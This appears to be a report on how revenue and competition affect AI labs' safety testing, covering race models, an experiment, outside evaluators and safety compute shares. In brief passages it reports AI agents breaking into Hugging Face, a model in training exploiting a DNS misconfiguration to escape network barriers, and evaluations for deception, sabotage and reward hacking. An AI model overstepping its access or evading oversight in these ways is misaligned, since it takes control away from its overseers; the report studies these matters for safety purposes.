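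OpenAI delayed advertising even though it was losing money and could have used the income, because it preferred to protect its position with users first. It put off revenue to compete with Google in 2025 and to avoid releasing an unsafe Astra model in 2026. Its leaders evidently accept delays when they consider the reason important enough, so a revenue target alone does not decide what happens to a launch.

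### How easily customers switch

Software developers switch models readily. Vercel runs a gateway that gives programmers access to many companies' models. On it, use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume cost per token falls* reports that in July 2026, three in four of the larger teams on the gateway changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. People who choose a service designed for swapping models are probably more willing to switch than most businesses.

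However, a team can change models without changing companies. Anthropic took more than 60% of spending on the gateway in every month from December 2025 to July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026). Tunguz found that models keep from under 10% to about 40% of their customers after five months, whereas software companies keep roughly 90%. But he measured loyalty to a model, so a customer who moves from an old Claude model to a new one may count as lost even though Anthropic still gets the money.

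The gateway's data also give a rough idea of what happens when a company's product is unavailable for a while. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, returned to the market in July after a suspension. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of spending at 61% in June and 65.1% in July. If the suspension explains the whole difference, it lowered Anthropic's share by about four percentage points, which the company quickly regained. This is weak evidence, because other models were entering and leaving the market in the same weeks, but it gives no sign that customers left for good.

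Larger swings between companies do happen. OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal chart based on data from OpenRouter, another service for reaching many models. Vercel's steadier numbers end before GPT-6 came out, so the two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict.

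Because switching is easy, customers may leave within days of a rival's launch, but they can return just as quickly when the late model arrives, so the company loses weeks of revenue but few customers for good. However, the venture capital firm a16z found in *State of AI* that users who switch because a new capability changes what they can do tend not to switch back. If that is right, a month's delay costs little when the release is an ordinary update, but a lab that is a month late with a breakthrough could lose customers for years. A lab often can't tell in advance whether its rival is about to release an ordinary update or a breakthrough.

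Large customers also have reasons to stay. The Indian Express reported that companies already using Claude a year earlier had increased their total spending about ninefold by September 2026, after subtracting those that left or cut back. This figure could hide many departures, since a few customers with enormous growth can outweigh many small ones that leave. Still, it suggests that Anthropic was not losing its existing business each time a competitor released something better.

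There is less evidence on ordinary chatbot users, but they seem slower to switch. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when Altman declared the code red, and it passed a billion the following year despite Gemini's growth. Many people probably use both. Some users don't want the newest model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained about the new model's colder tone, and the company brought the old one back. Users who mainly like a chatbot's manner would have little reason to leave if the next version took an extra month of testing.

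Businesses that care mostly about price and capability would be harder to keep through a long delay. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5. A lab that paused for a few weeks would mainly face two or three direct rivals, but after four months it could be charging for roughly what its customers can download for free.

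## Economic models and experiments on speed and safety

A lab that can afford to delay a release may still have a financial reason not to. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win a prize of 100, such as the profits from leading the market. There is a 10% chance that a model causes an accident so bad that neither company gets anything. One company could test for another month, which would lower that chance by 4 percentage points but cut its odds of winning from 50% to 45%. The lower risk is worth only about 2 to the company, because it has roughly an even chance of winning the prize. Its lower odds of winning cost it about 5, so it skips the test. If both companies test, their odds stay equal, the chance of an accident falls by 8 points, and each gains 4 compared with neither testing.

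The table gives the company's expected winnings in each case:

| | The rival tests | The rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | 49.0 | 42.3 |
| The company skips the test | 51.7 | 45.0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 2.7 more by skipping the test. Both therefore skip it and expect 45 each, although each would expect 49 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma disappears if testing loses the company few customers. If the month of testing lowered its odds by less than about 2 points, the company would test even against a rival that didn't. The table also leaves out harm to outsiders, so even if both companies test, they may test too little.

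### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and often-cited model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

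Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, but it also adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance at

safety = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams raise it to 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the danger disappears.

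This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the same example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival also cuts safety.

The chatbot market has not worked like this so far. Frontier models keep their lead for only about six weeks on average, and a company that falls behind can soon release something better. The economic model fits better if labs believe that whoever first automates AI research will stay ahead for good. They might then race to get there first even while customers move freely between their products.

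### Three motives for speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much each motive contributes. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to use for making AI models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

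Gan measures danger as hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe might happen, and adds it up over the takeoff. A total hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%. His "value of a month" is how much the total falls if development takes one month longer, so a value of 1% means a fall of 0.01. Delay helps because safety researchers keep learning, and in his main scenario a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But delay also means living longer with models that are already dangerous, so an extra month would only add risk if safety research achieved nothing.

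A racing lab slows down only if the value of a month is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 1/2.

With discounting alone, a lab would accept a month's delay if it removed at least 0.25% of the hazard. But each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all three labs, their relative positions would not change and they would count the whole hazard, so they would accept a month's delay that removed just 0.25%.

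The results differ enormously:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
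| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, if a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only to 54%, because the labs put all the rest into capability research. For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls from September 2026, to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

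A more surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, open models come out months late and labs keep some research private, so this result is a theoretical limit rather than a forecast.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan took three of the model's inputs, the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize, the 5% share for safety and a doubling of compute every six months. He also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and chose the value of κ that would make them do so.

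The 7.5% attributed to the contest is therefore whatever discounting and shared hazard don't explain about an assumed speed. If labs hurry for some other reason, such as a bill due next quarter, the formula includes that effect in the contest's share. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines how much of the gap between 8.3% and 0.25% he attributes to the contest.

The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk is also uncertain. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all of its own hazard, removing the contest eliminates another 39% of the original difference. The average of the two estimates is 65%, but it drops to 44% when he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The lower starting chance also reduces the value of a month at racing speed from 8.3% to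 1.7%. Below a starting chance of about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate at 5–10%, although they didn't ask the researchers to suppose that labs would race through a takeoff.

For chatbot companies, the model's most important omission is revenue. Its labs give some of their compute to customers, but income from those customers doesn't affect the labs' choices. The model also leaves out the risk of losing subscribers and the need to pay for compute contracts. Adding revenue could change the result in either direction. Labs would have a reason to move chips from research to serving customers, which would slow them down. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, which gives it a reason to hurry apart from winning a final prize.

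Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling however slowly the labs work, so it would grow nearly 3,000-fold over a long delay of 69 months, even though products would hardly improve for most of that time. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the promise of better models to pay for chips. Under a strict common rule, they would probably run short of money, which would slow the takeoff even more and could bankrupt a lab with large commitments.

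### When companies restrain themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes current profits in its model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the most advanced AI system gets ahead of safety research. From then on, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. Better technology raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

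In the simplest version, the danger is the same no matter how far ahead of safety the firms get. If the danger is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because each would earn more by racing. If it is above (1 − g) × α, they cannot both race at full speed forever, because a leader would gain by slowing down. When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms can keep to a safe pace if each threatens to race forever after any breach, but they will race if both expect a race.

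Commercial pressure can push firms toward racing in two ways here. When a better model adds more to profits, both thresholds rise, so it takes a greater danger to make firms hold back. Impatience has a similar effect when the danger grows with distance from safety, because the worst risks come later and impatient firms give them little weight. OpenAI's new guiding measure, time-discounted revenue, builds in some impatience, but Brockman's memo gave no discount rate, so it is unclear how much.

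Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model internally for a long time without its rival noticing, it can build a large lead before the rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made a race safer, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react. Labs make these choices again with every model, so the newer paper probably describes them better on this point.

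In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are less hopeful that firms will restrain themselves. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Once there are enough of them, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that dropped out would still be hit by a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

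In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money always makes firms faster, but its effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. Extra resources lower the risk in a market with few firms, because firms spend some of them on safety, but raise it in a crowded market. If frontier AI counts as a market with few firms, a revenue shortfall could make labs less safe, and a very profitable lab might be safer than a struggling one. The researchers do not say how many real companies would make a market crowded.

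### When competition increases safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about competition, but for ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. He considers one AI company that supplies a model to several competing businesses. In his example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers, and an agency loses reputation or pays a penalty if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency can make such errors rarer by training the model further on its own data. The AI company can also do more safety training, which helps every agency but is less suited to each one's work.

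Tsoy's agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains much less. Labs in Gan's model also try to take business from each other, but they compete on speed, which reduces safety.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the agencies spend too much from society's point of view. Tsoy finds that the level of spending that is best for companies and consumers together is higher than the level that maximizes industry profit. By his formulas, if the agencies' services are half interchangeable, at least eight agencies have to compete before their spending exceeds this joint optimum. If the services are 90% interchangeable, three are enough. His main measure of consumers' welfare leaves out direct harm from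 accidents, and including it would raise the desirable level of safety if accidents are mostly preventable.

Competition also reduces each agency's sales and profits, which weakens its incentive to invest. Adding competitors can therefore reduce total safety work, even though each agency still does more than the industry would choose.

The AI company may spend too little on safety training, because it benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it charges a fixed fee on top of running costs and gets half of what each agency gains from the model. With data that transfers moderately well, it would do about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay for more if they acted together, but each negotiates separately. They can make up for the missing training themselves, usually at greater expense. Someone who uses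 ChatGPT directly has no comparable way to make it safer.

Tsoy finds that the supplier invests more when it charges a fixed fee than when it charges by the token, because per-token pricing discourages use. This is relevant to Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from usage. Moving legal liability from the agencies to the supplier makes no difference in the model, because the supplier raises its fees. Adding new liability increases safety work if accidents are preventable. Otherwise, it mostly makes the product less profitable and can reduce safety work.

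Tsoy's conclusions are compatible with those of the race models because the models make different assumptions about who is harmed by an accident and whether safety takes time. In Tsoy's market, much of the harm falls on the business whose chatbot made the mistake, and that business can invest in safety without launching later. In a race, the harm falls on everyone, and testing gives the rival a head start. Competition may well improve how a customer service chatbot handles refunds while making labs less careful about agents that could escape their control. A lab can face both situations with the same model, and a week spent testing whether it could escape control would delay the whole release.

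### An experiment with a small race

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do when they face a similar choice. Their game follows earlier theoretical work such as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), in which two developers repeatedly decide whether to take safety precautions.

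The researchers recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

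A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

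Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the lowest-risk group and 56% in each of the other two. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter, but the results supported neither prediction.

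The large prize helps explain why so many people took the risk. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win. At a maximum risk of 60%, that choice carries less than a 7% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 103. The opponent then has a strong incentive to choose Unsafe too.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. In the simpler analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Falling behind, the effect in the paper's title, had a weaker influence. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was only just statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates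 suggest that being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose it again.

Fernández Domingos and Han describe these patterns as exploratory because they looked for them after their predictions failed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A lab whose accident would mostly hurt other people has less reason to be careful than these participants, though it also has to consider lawyers, regulators and its reputation.

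### Expert opinion and the state of the evidence

Many specialists think competition between labs is dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score among 24 risks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Even a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so the figure is not comparable with the 75% in Gan's scenario. Saeri and colleagues treat such numbers as summaries of expert opinion, not measured frequencies.

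Neither the models nor the experiment draws on records of how long real labs tested, what their rivals were doing then, or what went wrong afterwards. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues likewise describe an incentive to hurry, but not how often companies act on it. They add that AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives, so governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence.

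## Testing time, compute and staff for safety work

A company in a hurry can shorten its tests, give its safety researchers fewer chips, or move people from safety to products. Outsiders seldom see this. Developers usually publish who tested a model and what the testers looked for, but not when testing began and ended. They have only recently begun to publish how they divide their compute, and they reveal even less about staff.

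### How long outside testers get

Outside testing can begin before a model is finished. OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, OpenAI wrote that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates.

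Early access gives outside testers more time without delaying the launch, but the version they test may differ slightly from the one customers get. A developer could truthfully say that outsiders tested a model for two months even if they had the final version for only three days. Readers would need to know both periods to judge whether the launch date limited the testing.

Public accounts of 2026 models rarely give the time or resources spent on safety testing. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Its summary in *Scheming research* describes tests for deception and sabotage and comparisons with earlier models and pre-release versions, but does not give the number of days they took.

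The American government has come closer to setting a review period. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes a White House framework that would give federal officials up to 30 days to review certain frontier models before wider release. The framework is voluntary, and officials might get much less time. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* criticizes the framework for covering models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" without clearly defining either term, and for exempting open models. Under the earlier assumptions about a successful model, a full month's delay could cost a company about $1 billion, but only if the model was otherwise ready for release. If the company runs its own tests during the same weeks, the review may delay the launch by a few days or not at all.

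One outside investigation in 2026 was short of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually had six, or 18 working days among the three of them. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators' own report describes this use of AI agents. The investigation took place after the accident, so the short visit doesn't show that a launch date cut testing short.

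METR has also tried to make its work less dependent on launch dates. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer, and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined each company as a whole and wants to repeat the review periodically. A company can't shorten such a review by moving a launch forward, but it also doesn't have to delay a launch until the review is finished, so it can sell a model for months before METR's concerns about it become public.

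### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised them "employee-like access".

The companies initially wanted stricter terms. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express, cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. They worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

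The worry has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But to judge a model's danger, evaluators need some of the information companies want to keep secret, such as how they trained it. Reuters's reporting is fairly good evidence of a commercial interest limiting safety work, though it relies on unnamed sources.

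Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account left out some of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

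Anthropic announced its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has much less freedom. It is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs permission to publish.

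OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set out agreements with four organizations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to weaken the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to earn a high score), according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. The fourth, Goodfire, will study models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

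Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. When approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

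The rules on publishing what OpenAI employees tell Apollo can make it harder to learn whether revenue affects safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. So if an engineer told Apollo that managers had cut a test from three weeks to one, readers might learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz still welcomes the program because the assessors are credible and he thinks nobody forced OpenAI to accept them.

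Neither company has given the evaluators a say over when a model goes on sale. The evaluators' schedules are also too long for a market in which a frontier model leads for about 41 days on average. Transluce's six-week schedule is slightly longer than that, and Apollo's four-month schedule is about three times as long. The assessments can improve how OpenAI trains and tests its next models, but they will often come too late to affect the release of the current one.

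### Automated tests

Automation could make up for some lost time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously attacking its research systems. The models try to reach the live internet, break through security barriers or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A human team could not keep this up day and night, and the attacks need not delay a launch.

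The automated attackers do not catch everything, however. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that on 20 September a research model in training used a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, to get around OpenAI's network barriers and gain limited internet access. If the automated attackers were already running, they had missed the mistake or nobody had fixed it.

Anthropic also relies on automation for supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions in the month, or about 700 a day. If a person needed five minutes to work out whether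 each one was a false alarm, a harmless error or an attempt to evade control, reviewing them would occupy about seven people full time.

AI can also help with this kind of judgment, but the Hugging Face investigation gives reasons for caution. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote in August that reports from their analysis agents were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". In their published findings, the investigators described the agents' judgment as significantly worse than human researchers'. Newer models may do better, but the investigators were studying unfamiliar behavior by many agents at once, the sort of problem a safety team most needs to recognize before a launch.

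Running more tests also doesn't help much if they measure the wrong thing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the dangers of AI automating AI research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still have been right. A survey is much quicker than an experiment that measures how AI changes people's work, but METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

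The claim that automated tests do more in less time is probably true of tests that already exist and have clear right answers. It is much weaker for new kinds of misbehavior, where people first have to work out what to look for. If a company cuts its testing schedule from two months to one because its software runs twice as fast, it also halves the time its staff have to think about the results.

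### Safety's share of compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists the work counted as safety: alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend; interpretability, which studies what happens inside them; and evaluations.

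The 6% is a share of research compute and excludes the chips that serve customers. If the July week was typical, Anthropic spent about $360 million on compute for safety research in the first half of 2026, out of at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. That is 4% of all its compute spending, or a little over 2 cents for each dollar of revenue. For comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which also have to cover staff pay.

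Anthropic considers its figure of 6% of compute for safety conservative because it classed projects as capability work when they helped safety and capability equally. It also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training a huge model. An interpretability researcher can spend months on one small part of a model without using many chips, so safety's share of researchers or of management's attention may differ from its share of compute.

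Safety work used 12% of the research compute directed by AI agents but averaged 6% of research compute overall, so its share of the rest must have been below 6%. That would make sense if the rest included the largest training runs. A single week's figure can also mislead, because the start or end of one big training run may change the percentage a lot even if the safety team's work doesn't change.

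According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), OpenAI pledged in 2023 to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Because the pledge didn't cover compute secured later, OpenAI could have kept it in full while giving the work a smaller share of its chips each year. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of the original amount is only 2.5% of the total after three years. If compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending recently did, that share falls to 0.3% over the same period.

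OpenAI's new monitoring of its frontier models adds about 20% to compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If the overhead applies evenly, monitoring a training run that costs $100 million would cost another $20 million. Research into safer models can often be delayed a month without anyone noticing, but monitoring has to grow with use. Cutting monitoring would quickly free up compute for a manager who was short of chips.

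Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish a full breakdown of their compute use every two weeks and have outsiders audit it. Their example company uses 4% of its compute for research that does little for capabilities, another 4% for filters that detect misuse, and 64% for capability research. They would count a project as capability work if it made models more capable in any way, even if its main purpose was safety. Anthropic's rule is presumably more lenient toward such projects, so its 6% figure could be lower under Dean and Larsen's rule.

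| Figure | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety research, one week in July 2026 | 6% | Compute for AI research and development |
| The same research, if that week was typical | About 4% | All spending on compute and infrastructure |
| Anthropic's safety projects run by AI agents | 12% | Research compute that AI agents directed |
| OpenAI's pledge of 2023 | 20% | Compute the company had secured by 2023, spread over four years |
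| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% | Extra compute on top of other work |
| Dean and Larsen's example | 4% | All compute, with safety filters counted separately |

Auditors would have trouble telling safety work from capability work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also improves the product. A company under pressure could therefore raise its safety percentage by describing more projects as safety work, without changing any of them. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, so that readers can judge the labels.

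### Where more safety compute could come from

A lab that wanted more chips for safety work would have to take them from customers or capability research. Gan compares these options in a model of a single lab, using the same 18-month takeoff as his work on racing labs. The lab starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers.

Safety research has diminishing returns in the model. If s is safety's share of compute, researchers learn at a speed of

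½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

compared with the starting speed. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only 21%, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. By the same formula, halving the share would slow learning by only 15%. A lab that believed this might conclude that cutting safety compute was fairly harmless. Gan assumed the formula and did not estimate it from any lab's results.

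The value customers get from the service also falls proportionally less than their share of the compute. If that share drops from 45% to 35.2%, the value falls by 11.5%, and safety work can have nearly 15% of the compute. Spending more of the extra safety compute early works better, since knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. With the same loss to customers, spending it this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the lab starts with a lower risk.

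Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time as well as more chips. In Gan's main example, this reduces the danger by 25% more per unit of compute. It also delays the finished model, which would benefit customers. Halving the research share moves the end of the takeoff from month 18 to about month 22.

Which option harms customers less depends on how much of its compute the lab already puts into research. Gan finds that above about 64%, taking compute from capability research harms them less. By his reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so he concludes that the compute should come from capability research. This conclusion is fragile because Gan also gives a higher estimate of the share that serves paying customers, up to 38%, which would leave 62% for everything else, just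 below the threshold.

A company with large bills to pay faces a different choice from the lab in Gan's model, which has no revenue target and a regulator that cares about the services customers receive. A real lab loses sales immediately if it takes chips from customers, but if it takes them from capability research, it loses sales only when its next model comes out late. OpenAI's preference for revenue that arrives soon would slightly favor taking chips from research. But Anthropic earns most of its income from models less than six months old, so a late model would soon reduce its sales.

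### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Ordinary customers waited about two months for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

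The restriction was also good publicity, because it made the model seem too dangerous to sell. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review by the research group Epoch AI, found that the danger was at least partly real. The model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding new flaws was unclear. Anthropic probably gave up some sales for a sound reason, and its reputation may have gained enough to make up for part of the loss.

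Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, to strengthen security around a recent model. The company told investors that this pause lasted more than a month. The delay is weaker evidence that safety can outweigh revenue, because the theft of a model would have been commercially disastrous as well as dangerous, so a company that cared only about money might have made the same decision.

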